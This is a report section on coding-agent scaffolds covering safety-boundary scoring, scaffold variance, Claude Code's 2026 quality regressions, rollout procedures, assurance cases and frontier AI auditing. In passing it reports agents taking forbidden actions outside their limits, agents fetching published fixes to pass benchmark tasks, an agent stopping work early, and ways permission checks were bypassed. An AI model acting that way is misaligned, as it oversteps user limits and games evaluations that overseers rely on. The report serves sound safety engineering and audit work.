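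| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

All three models completed more of their tasks in the maker's scaffold. The Claude models also stayed within their limits more often there, but GPT-5.4 did so less often. A team that measured only completed tasks would have counted Codex as an improvement for GPT-5.4.

The scoring partly explains the result for Codex. Each violation subtracts 0.15 or 0.30 points from the score for its type, and repeats count in full, so four serious violations are enough to reduce that score to zero, the minimum. An agent that takes more actions has more chances to lose points, and GPT-5.4 took substantially more in Codex than in OpenClaw. Its violations per action may have changed much less than its score.

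Liu and colleagues conclude that the scaffold's design limits how safely agents can be used, but their experiment doesn't fully test this. HarnessAudit checks its rules after a run ends, and the agents never see them. A company that wrote the same rules into its permission check could have blocked many of the forbidden calls. The scores therefore show how agents behave when little is blocked, and give a good idea of how often a permission check would have to intervene.

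### How much scaffolds change performance

Scaffold comparisons also need to measure how much results vary by chance, and most don't. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured this by rerunning the same model in the same scaffold with nothing changed. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench's human-checked set.

On the 45 hardest tasks, a rerun changed a median of 13% of results. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. No scaffold was best overall. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, though Claude Code sends about 17,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends fewer than 1,000.

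Some pairings of model and scaffold did affect how many tasks were solved. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode's solve rate was 8 to 9 points lower than that of the other two scaffolds, probably in part because it doesn't prompt the model to continue when a reply reaches the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks. Costs also depended on the pairing. For one model, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, while for another the gap was under 10%.

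Other 2026 studies reported much larger effects. According to Liu and Han, Yao and colleagues found a spread of 23.8 points among six scaffolds, and Zheng and colleagues found a spread of 27.4 points among five. But nearly all such figures come from single runs, and part of the difference can be due to how well the researchers connected each scaffold to the benchmark. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, one scaffold's score rose from 19.1% to 73.4% once it was fully connected. By contrast, *Agents' Last Exam*, by Sun and colleagues, found a spread of 4.9 points among five scaffolds with one model and 16.8 points among twelve models with one scaffold.

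Liu and Han's results are the most convincing, because they include reruns and use the scaffolds as shipped. They also show that a single run can mislead. All three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other in one run, but in the next, mini-SWE-agent trailed OpenCode by a statistically significant 3.4 points. The test environment can mislead too. In early runs with web access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts fetched the published fix from GitHub, so Liu and Han discarded them and cut off the network.

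A good production scaffold, then, seems to add little to a capable model's success rate on most tasks. Scaffolds may still differ in safety. In HarnessAudit, moving GPT-5.4 from OpenClaw to Codex changed boundary compliance by 0.19 and task completion by 0.10. But the published table gives no reruns or margins of error, so some of that difference may be due to chance.

### How many runs a comparison needs

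Suppose an agent solves 70% of its tasks, and the team wants to know whether a new version of the scaffold has reduced this to 67%. By the usual convention, the test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and detect a real fall of this size 80% of the time. If each version attempts its own random set of tasks, the number each one needs is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

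The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure the random variation in the two success rates. With success rates of 0.70 and 0.67, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.431 / 0.0009, or about 3,760 tasks per version.

Halving the fall a team wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of runs it needs, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. With 100 runs per version, the number each Qwen Code release got in the 35-release experiment, a team can reliably detect a fall from 70% only if it is at least about 19 points, to 51%. Results vary less when the success rate is near 100%, so a team needs fewer runs. Gringras calculates that 500 cases per group are enough to detect a fall of 5.8 points from 90%.

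A team can save most of this effort by giving both versions the same tasks. A task that both solve, or both fail, reveals nothing about which version is better, so only the tasks on which they disagree count. The formula becomes

*n* = 7.85 × *s* / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *s* is the share of tasks with different results. If the two results on each task were unrelated, *s* would be about 43% and the team would save nothing. In practice, easy tasks are easy for both versions. With Liu and Han's figure of 13%, the number drops to about 1,130.

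| Fall from 70% | Separate tasks, per version | Same tasks for both, 13% with different results |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3,760 | 1,130 |
| 5 points | 1,370 | 410 |
| 10 points | 350 | 100 |

Very small test sets are of little use even with pairing. Two runs of Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks give different results on about six of them. If one version does better on all six, the probability of a result that one-sided arising by chance is 2 × (1/2)^6, or 3%, which is only just significant. If it does better on only five, the result is not significant.

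SWE-bench's human-checked set has only 500 tasks, so a team that needs 1,130 has to find more or repeat some. If the change affects all tasks about equally, running about 380 tasks three times with each version works as well and takes as many runs, but the result applies more narrowly to those tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 cost about $0.40 per attempt on Liu and Han's hard tasks, so 1,130 attempts with each version would cost roughly $900. An AI company can afford that before a release, and probably also a closer search like the one in which Anthropic removed lines from Claude Code's prompt one at a time to measure their effect.

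Rare harmful actions are harder to test for. If an agent takes no forbidden action in 300 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 1%, because an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a forbidden action (0.99^300). To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence, a team would need about 30,000 clean runs. Even those might never test the permission check, because the model might never request a forbidden command. A stand-in model can be scripted to request one every time, so a single run can expose a broken check.

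## Releasing changes and undoing them

Some faults get past every test because users do things with a scaffold that nobody tried beforehand. The harm then depends on how many people receive the new version at once, how soon the team notices the fault and how quickly it can restore the previous version. Claude Code's decline in quality in spring 2026 is an unusually well-documented case. Anthropic's postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the decline to three separate changes.

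### Three changes in six weeks

The first change was a deliberate trade-off. Claude Code sends the model an effort setting with each request, and higher effort means longer reasoning. In February, Anthropic set the default to high for Claude Opus 4.6, and some users complained that the program thought for so long it seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. Anthropic made medium the default on 4 March and explained the change in a notice inside the product. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people left it at medium, so Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, after 34 days. It had known about the drop in quality from its tests but misjudged how much users would mind.

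The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. The scaffold normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the context, so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also cache recently processed text so that the next request needs less processing, but they discard the cache when a session sits idle. When a user returns to an idle session, the servers therefore have to process the whole history again. Anthropic wanted to reduce that processing by deleting old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Instead, the scaffold deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block of reasoning.

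The model kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also kept invalidating the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowance early. The change had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, tests of the whole program and use by Anthropic's staff. Anthropic took over a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April, 15 days after the change went out.

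The third change was a line in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 writes more than its predecessor, so when Anthropic released it on 16 April, the company also told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. During its investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt to measure their effects on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with this line for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. The company probably found this fault so quickly because it was already investigating the earlier complaints.

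Anthropic does not say how many tasks the 3% figure is based on. A drop that small can easily happen by chance when a team tests many lines on many evaluations, but chance is less likely here because the drop appeared with two models.

### Why detection took so long

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but at first could not distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) puts the time from the first change to the public explanation at seven weeks.

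Many of the company's own staff used a build meant for testing new features, so they were less likely to notice problems in the public build. An internal experiment with message queues made the caching bug harder to reproduce. A separate change to how the product displays reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build.

The bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which Anthropic calls a corner case. Willison (2026) writes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 such sessions open and probably spends more time in them than in new ones. A test suite that starts every test with a fresh session would miss this state, however common it is among users.

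A more obvious fault took far less time to resolve. In January, a version of Claude Code leaked memory, and Anthropic resolved the incident 48 minutes after announcing that it had identified the problem (Anthropic, *Some users are experiencing memory leaks in Claude Code 2.1.27*, 2026).

Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code changes again. The reviewer found the caching bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had all the relevant code repositories, but not when it used Opus 4.6. The bug involved Claude Code, Anthropic's API and the model's reasoning, so a reviewer limited to one repository could easily miss it. Opus 4.7 was released three weeks after the bug was. The test covered only one known bug and didn't count false alarms, so it supports giving reviewers more context but doesn't show how many new bugs Opus 4.7 would catch.

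A reviewing model from another company may miss different bugs than the first reviewer. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the blogger paddo (2026) found 51 reviews in which another company's model examined a change that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest, because the serious bugs came from only about ten changes and some may have entered the code between the two reviews.

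### What 6,852 session files could establish

During the decline, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files. The GitHub user benvanik posted a version with the method and detailed figures, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Claude produced the analysis from the logs of four software projects between 30 January and 1 April.

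| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These figures are good evidence that the agent's behavior changed, because the first two count its actions rather than users' feelings about it. They are much weaker evidence of why it changed. The analysis attributed this to Anthropic hiding the model's reasoning from users, a change that spread to all of these sessions between 5 and 12 March. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display.

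InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes the symptoms as closely matching Anthropic's three causes, but the dates match less well. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. The data also cover only the first week of the caching bug and none of the period with the new prompt line.

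Adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, probably also contributed. Cherny mentioned that Opus 4.6 had launched with it on 9 February. After examining five transcripts from another user, Cherny reported in a later reply that the model had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, although the effort setting was high. The postmortem does not list adaptive thinking among the causes.

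The user's own work had also changed, from at most three simultaneous sessions in February to ten or more in March. The early period is also a small baseline, with about 1,160 edits compared with about 14,900 in the last period. A filter for phrases such as "good stopping point" caught the agent 173 times after 8 March and never before, but this figure has little value because the user seems to have written the filter only after the behaviour had started.

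A vendor that had tracked reads per edit across many users could have seen a warning in February, but it would still have needed a comparison group of users on the old version to find out which change was responsible.

### Would the same process catch a safety regression?

The three changes reduced quality, but no report appears to link them to a failed guard or other safety harm. Fortune (2026) reports that security professionals warned of dangerously degraded code, which is a risk to the programs users were writing.

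The case is weak evidence about permission checks with fixed rules, because a scripted test can expose a fault in such a check much more easily than an evaluation can detect a small loss of quality. Also, the caching bug deleted the model's reasoning but not the user's messages, so a rule such as "never deploy without asking" stayed in the context.

The case is more worrying for protections that depend on what stays in the model's context. A routine that trims the context ran far more often than intended and still passed every check. If it had also trimmed the user's messages, the checks would probably have missed that, unless one of them tested whether a particular rule was still in the context after the session had been idle for an hour.

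A broken guard would probably also take longer to detect after release, because it usually doesn't annoy people every day as forgetfulness does. If a fault makes the scaffold ask for permission less often than it should, some users may even prefer the new version.

Safety-relevant faults do reach released versions. Anthropic's *Changelog* for version 2.1.251 lists several fixes to file permission checks, including checks that had let the agent reach files outside the approved location. It doesn't state how long the faults had existed or whether anyone had exploited them.

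### What Anthropic has reported since April

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public build. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to do further ablations. Changes that might make the agent less capable would get soak periods (a minimum time in use before wider release) and gradual rollouts. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* asked why Anthropic had not caught these faults after making a similar promise in September 2025, "Quality evaluations in more places".

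The company does not seem to have published a point-by-point account of its progress, but its staff have described several relevant practices. Willison (2026) interviewed two team members in July in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*. They said that the system prompt's owner must approve every change to it, that different models get different prompts, and that the team turns user complaints into evaluations. When asked whether they could be sure that a prompt change improved the product, Cat Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence".

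In October, *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) described how the team releases changes. A typical change starts behind a switch and goes first to Anthropic's employees, then to users on the "latest" channel, and later to those on "stable". The change's author and an on-call engineer watch for problems and can turn the switch off. This fits the promise of gradual rollouts. But employees who get new features early may not be using the public build, and in spring the difference between their build and the public one helped hide the caching bug.

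Osmani, Lunt and Wang also report that the share of code changes the team had to reverse fell by more than 40% from June to September, while the number of changes more than doubled. If the number of changes had exactly doubled and the share reversed had fallen by 40%, the team would have reversed 20% more changes in total.

Clinton estimates in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that Anthropic's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service, claude.ai. That would be a substantial improvement, but the other two thirds would still have reached users.

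One change since April weakened human oversight, apparently by design. Alders (2026) reports in *Claude Code* that a release on 1 July let the agent continue if the user did not answer its question within 60 seconds, and that the documentation mentioned this only later. The change might well have scored as an improvement in a quality evaluation, since the agent would finish more tasks. The team therefore has to check such a change against its hazard analysis, which would show why silence can't count as approval when the agent asks a question like "May I deploy?"

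### How many people a fault reaches

Suppose a million people use a scaffold every day, and a new version has a fault that causes one failure per 1,000 users per day. One in 20 failures leads to a report, and the team recognises the problem after ten reports. The expected number of reports per day is

users × share on the new version × failures per user × share reported.

If everyone is on the new version, the team gets 1,000,000 × 1 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50 reports a day and notices the problem after about five hours. If only 1% of users are on it, the team gets one report every two days and takes 20 days to notice. The table also assumes that finding the cause and reversing the change takes another week, roughly as it did with the caching bug.

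| Failures per user per day | Share on the new version | Users exposed | Time until ten reports | Failures before reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 10,000 | 2 days | 900 |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 29 minutes | 70,200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 20 days | 270 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 5 hours | 7,200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10,000 | 2,000 days | about 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 20 days | 270 |

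It takes about 200 failures to produce ten reports, whatever the size of the rollout. Starting with 1% of users does reduce the harm during the week when the team knows something is wrong but hasn't yet fixed it. The calculation also depends on the team recognising the ten reports among unrelated complaints, which Anthropic found hard in March.

Counting failures automatically works better than waiting for reports. If the scaffold records each failure, ten are enough to trigger an alert, and the fault that occurs once per 1,000 users produces ten failures in the 1% group in one day. This only works for failures the software can detect, such as a crash or a command that ran without an approval record. A short trial with 1% of users is almost useless for the rarest fault in the table, so the team has to look for that fault with scripted tests before release.

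### A release procedure

A staged rollout for a change to grade A code, the most safety-critical, could look like this:

| Who gets the change | Minimum soak time | What the team should look for |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, on the exact public build | 2 days | Faults in old, interrupted and resumed sessions |
| 1% of users, chosen at random | 3 days | Common faults, compared with users on the old version |
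| 10% of users | 3 days | Less common faults and unusual set-ups |
| Everyone | 14 days before the old version goes | Rare faults |

Changes to menus can skip most of this, but changes to prompts and default settings can't. All three of Anthropic's changes affected behaviour across whole sessions, though one was only to a default setting and another involved only a sentence in a prompt.

An urgent security fix needs a faster release, because a 1% rollout would leave 99% of users with a known vulnerability. A fix that only makes a guard stricter can go to everyone within a day, since the most likely side effect is the agent refusing some harmless commands.

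The team should write down its stop criteria before the rollout starts, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. For a coding agent, the rollout could stop if:

- the scaffold runs even one command that it should have refused;
- users of the new version interrupt the agent at least 25% more often than users of the old one;
- the agent uses at least 20% more tokens per task.

The last two require comparisons, which are meaningful only if the small groups produce enough data. The first requires no comparison, and any on-call engineer should be able to stop the rollout without asking the author of the change.

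Teams also need to rehearse the rollback. For the online shop's coding agent, a tester could start a session on the new version, forbid deployments, return to the old version, resume the session and check that the prohibition and any approval records are still there. Knight Capital shows what can happen without a rehearsal. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, its engineers tried to stop the company's losses by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old trading code there as well.

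After a rollback, the team should check that the old behaviour has returned. InfoQ reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief stayed in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal. Comparing the assembled prompt with the approved version would show in seconds whether they were still there. Rolling back the software can't restore files that an agent has deleted or recall emails it has sent. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) treats changes that can't be undone as a separate problem. A team should give these changes the longest soak times.

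Changes to grade A code should be released one at a time. Anthropic released its prompt line together with a new model, so either could have caused a complaint that week. Claude Code went from version 2.1.116 on 20 April to 2.1.198 on 1 July, more than one version number a day, and a team working at that pace can't set aside a separate week for each change. It can test several grade A changes on separate groups of users, so that nobody gets two at once, and then extend them to more users one after another.

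A public change log should list new defaults, prompt changes and changes to guards on the day they first reach users, even if only the 1% group. Laurenzo blamed the hidden reasoning partly because that change was visible in the session files. With a dated list of all changes, outside analysts could have tested other explanations. During an incident, the company should also post a notice in the log that it is investigating, as Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, recommended in comments to LeadDev. Users could then report the fault while it is still happening and attach their version number and session record.

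## Making the assurance case and having it audited

An assurance case, which many engineers call a safety case, is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It brings together the evidence a careful team produces as it reviews, configures, tests and releases its scaffold, from review comments to release logs. A hospital could not tell from any single piece of that evidence whether the agent might damage its file server. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Engineers are supposed to keep the document up to date until the system is retired.

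### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby developed a stricter version of the method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes its parts. A claim states that something has a property, such as that a train is safe. Evidence establishes facts that bear on the claim, and an argument explains why those facts, or smaller claims, are enough to support it. Side claims state the argument's assumptions.

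The remaining part is the defeater, a recorded doubt. It can be a reason to think that a claim is false, or that the evidence doesn't support the claim even if it is true. Bloomfield and Rushby want teams to look for doubts actively, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that agrees with them. Bloomfield and Rushby also prefer deductive arguments, in which the main claim must be true if all the smaller claims are.

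### One claim, worked through

Suppose the online shop wants assurance that every command that writes outside the project folder is approved before it runs. The team first has to define its terms. "Writes" should include deleting and renaming files, and "command" should include anything a command starts.

"Approval" is harder to define. Barbaste and colleagues describe how, in Codex, a written rule, a reviewing model or a hook (an outside program that can allow or block an action) can allow a command without anyone being asked. The shop decides that only a developer's "yes" to that exact command counts as approval.

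The team can then split the claim into four smaller ones. A launcher here is the piece of code that starts commands.

| Smaller claim | Main evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every command goes through one launcher | Two reviewers trace every place in the code that can start a program | A plugin starts programs by another route |
| The launcher runs a command outside the sandbox only with a matching approval | Review of the launcher; scripted tests with missing, old and altered approvals | The approval screen shows only part of a long command |
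| A command inside the sandbox can't write outside the folder | Property-based tests; a check of the writable folders at every start | The operating system has an unknown flaw |
| Users run the code and settings that the team examined | Release records with fingerprints of the program and its configuration | Someone changes a setting during a session |

If all four are true, so is the main claim. A command that writes outside the folder can't have run in the sandbox, so the launcher must have run it outside the sandbox, which it does only with an approval.

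Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. Review can cover code that no test reaches. Tests can expose mistakes that every reviewer overlooked, but only if the generated commands trigger them. The configuration check shows that a particular installation has the right list of folders. Release records are needed to show that all this evidence concerns a version that customers have.

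Logs from a staged rollout add evidence from real use if they show a matching approval for every command run outside the sandbox. But the launcher writes those logs, so a program that bypassed the launcher would leave no entry.

The team also has to deal with each doubt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three outcomes, and the shop's case could include all of them:

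- **The team refutes the doubt.** A link inside the folder might lead outside it. Tests with such links show that the sandbox blocks the write.
- **The doubt is correct, so the team changes the system or the claim.** A tool from an outside server might write files without using the launcher. The team either puts those tools in the sandbox or limits the claim to shell commands.
- **The team accepts the doubt as a remaining risk.** Nobody can rule out an unknown flaw in the operating system.

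According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a Claude Code plugin can contain code that runs inside the program and, in some set-ups, approves a call that a deny rule refuses. An assurance case for Claude Code would therefore have to exclude such plugins or examine them.

A long list of doubts can also mislead. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that superficial doubts can inflate confidence and that confidence figures can give an illusion of rigour. It recommends recording the reasons for each doubt, its possible impact and, above all, any reasons for dismissing it.

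### What 3,000 clean tests can show

Suppose the team runs 3,000 independent tests of the claim and none fails. As with clean runs of an agent, the upper bound on the true failure rate *p* is the value that would make *n* clean tests in a row only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. Statisticians call this calculation the rule of three. At a million commands a day, that bound allows up to 1,000 failures a day. The true number may well be zero, but the tests can't show that.

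| Failures the team wants to rule out, at a million commands a day | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| More than 1,000 a day | 3,000 |
| More than 10 a day | 300,000 |
| More than 1 a day | 3 million |
| More than 1 a year | 1.1 billion |

These figures assume that the tests resemble ordinary commands. If every test attempts a forbidden write, the bound applies only to such attempts. If one real command in 100 is such an attempt, 3,000 clean tests would be consistent with up to ten failures a day.

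In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli showed how quickly such numbers become impractical. If a flight system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in ten hours, testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. A launcher is much easier to test because it doesn't have to run in real time. At a tenth of a second per test, 1,000 machines could finish 1.1 billion tests in about 30 hours.

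Making the tests independent and realistic is harder. Running the same command a billion times provides little more evidence than running it once. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical paper that uses the rule, also raises the question of how thoroughly researchers looked for harm. A scaffold test that inspects only the neighbouring folder would miss a write to the user's home folder, however often it ran.

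A second protection helps less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. If the permission check and the sandbox each failed once in 1,000 attempts, both would fail together once in a million only if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli found no good basis for assuming independence even between separately written programs. If both protections use the same routine to work out where a path leads, one bug can defeat them both.

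### Simpler designs and formal proof

A failure rate also means little when an attacker chooses the commands, because an attacker who finds one that gets past the guard can use it every time. Against attackers, the team needs an argument that covers all possible inputs.

The easiest way to make an assurance case is often to simplify the design. One example is the small program that guards the shop's deployment key. Another is a sandbox that makes only the project folder writable, so the launcher doesn't have to interpret shell commands. The team can then try to prove mathematically that no input makes the small amount of remaining logic break its rules.

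Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has offered analysis of agents' permission rules since March 2026. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a gateway outside the agent's code that allows or denies each tool request. The gateway's rules are written in Cedar, a language without loops, so a program can turn them into formulas and analyze every possible request.

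AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example of a change that a reviewer would probably misread. A rule allows bulk discounts except on limited editions. Someone adds a condition so that the exception applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The rule is longer and looks stricter, but an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The analysis identifies the new rule as more permissive, but it doesn't cover requests that bypass the gateway.

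*How Agents Ask for Permission* found many formal policies but no proof that the code enforcing them was correct. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) come closer to such a proof in *Agenra*. They used Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs about programs, to write the code that checks each call, and their proofs are about the same code that runs.

Shivakumar and colleagues also show that widening a permission can block a legitimate workflow. Suppose an agent may delete B once and A once, and the scaffold checks the permissions in that order. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either object. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission and can't delete B, because the remaining permission covers only A. The agent can also now delete A twice. The researchers tested their method on 51 changes they wrote themselves. It certified all 21 that kept every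 legitimate workflow intact and none of the 30 that broke one.

This kind of certificate doesn't prove that a system is safe. In one case, a higher sending limit kept every workflow intact but allowed a report meant to go out only once to be sent a second time with approval. The proofs also assume that calls arrive one at a time. Users still have to trust the Python code around the checker, the tools themselves and the judgement of whoever approves a call.

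Other systems use a language model to write the rules:

- In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts rules, which then go through a formal check and an administrator's review before use.
- Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FAVA*, have a model translate each task into constraints. A solver then checks every action with real effects before it runs.
- *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) turns system prompts and tool descriptions into Cedar rules.

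A model that misunderstands the task can write rules that pass every formal check and still allow actions they should block, so someone who knows the task should read the rules.

The most useful proof papers state their limits. *PerMIT* (2026) has computer-checked theorems about protecting an agent's memory from tampering, and lists the parts proved only on paper, such as those for memory shared between users. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) separates what Lean has checked from assumptions about the deployed system, such as that its hooks catch every action. A scaffold team could copy such a list into its record of doubts.

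A proof would help the shop most with the second of the smaller claims, about matching approvals. The third depends on an operating system with millions of lines of code, and no proof about the launcher can show which version a customer has installed.

### The January 2026 auditing proposal

A company that writes its own assurance case has an interest in the conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to non-public information verify AI companies' safety and security claims. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

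The proposal covers both deployed systems and systems that a company uses only internally. Auditors would examine models, the software around them, computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. The proposal focuses on developers of the most capable closed models. Its definition of a developer includes companies that significantly extend a model, for example by adding tool use, so a firm that builds a scaffold around someone else's model might count.

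Two of the mistakes that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid involve scaffolds. One is "configuration drift", in which the model stays the same but a new prompt, tool or memory setting makes the audit result out of date. The other is assuming that a system is safe because its components are.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The costs are loose estimates, and the readiness dates reflect expectations in January 2026.

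| Level | Duration | Typical access | Cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Models through an interface, a little internal information | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or more | Internal documents, staff interviews, power to remove and examine every safeguard | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
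| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, though they still assume nobody is actively deceiving them. Only AAL-4 aims to rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AAL-1 be the minimum for frontier AI and that the leading companies reach AAL-2 soon.

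The lead auditor must not own shares in the company, and payment must not depend on the result. Audit firms should keep consulting separate, avoid relying on one client for their income, and observe waiting periods when staff move between auditor and company. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

AAL-2 is probably the right template for a scaffold audit. An auditor has to be able to remove a safeguard to find out whether the tests would detect its absence, and an auditor who only uses the model through an interface may never see the launcher.

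### A procedure for auditing a scaffold

The proposal covers a whole company, so it doesn't go into detail on permission checks. The procedure below applies its principles to the shop's claim. Before starting, the auditor and the company agree on the exact wording of the claim, the release and the settings it covers. The auditor then requests:

- the assurance case, with all doubts, including dismissed ones;
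- the source code of that release, the instructions for building it and a list of outside packages with their fingerprints;
- the full configuration, including switches the company can change remotely;
- the hazard analysis, review records, tests and release logs;
- every bug report about the guards, and every emergency exception to the review rules.

If the company refuses an item without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about it, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, and record the refusal in the published report.

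The auditor should read all of the launcher and sandbox code, because it is small. There are too many code changes to read them all, so the auditor should draw a random sample from the version history, never from a list the company has prepared. If 5% of all changes skipped their required approval, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The sample should include some changes to code the team graded as harmless, to check whether the grading was correct. A script on the company's own machines can compare every logged command that ran outside the sandbox with the approval records and show the auditor only the mismatches, which also protects users' privacy.

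Next, the auditor repeats the important checks:

1. Build the scaffold from the source and compare it with the copy that customers download.
2. Run the property-based tests with newly generated commands, including links and chained commands.
3. Disable the sandbox on purpose and confirm that the company's tests fail.
4. Use a scripted model to request forbidden writes in new, resumed and compacted sessions, from helper agents, and in runs without a person present.

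The last step needs this variety because permissions can differ between kinds of session. In August, the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* corrected its account of resumed sessions to list three exceptions to the permission mode instead of one. In November, it added that some outside tool servers load without an approval prompt when the program runs non-interactively.

Finally, the auditor states which changes void the result:

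| Change after the audit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Launcher, sandbox, approval records or their tests | Void until the auditor has read the change and repeated the tests |
| A new tool, plugin system or other way to start programs | Void until the auditor has traced the new route |
| A looser default or remote switch | Void |
| A new version of an outside package that runs alongside the launcher | Void until someone has checked its source and contents |
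| A new operating system version | Repeat the sandbox tests |
| A new model | No effect if only people can approve commands; void if a model can |
| Menus and help text | No effect, if a fault there can't reach the launcher |

Package updates belong on this list, even routine ones. On 21 October 2026, the release system for LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to many companies' models, published a compromised version. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that had been in a public repository since May. An auditor who had approved a scaffold with the previous version would have known nothing about the new one.

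### Cost, secrecy, paperwork and speed

OpenAI can easily afford a million dollars, but a small vendor can't. An audit of one claim about a small launcher should cost much less. Two people working for four weeks at an assumed $300 an hour each would cost about $96,000. Reusable templates, such as those in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), could reduce the work.

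One audit can also serve every customer. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They concluded that such customers would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the AI component, which frontier developers don't currently provide. A very small vendor may be better off just running its agent in a throwaway container with nothing valuable inside.

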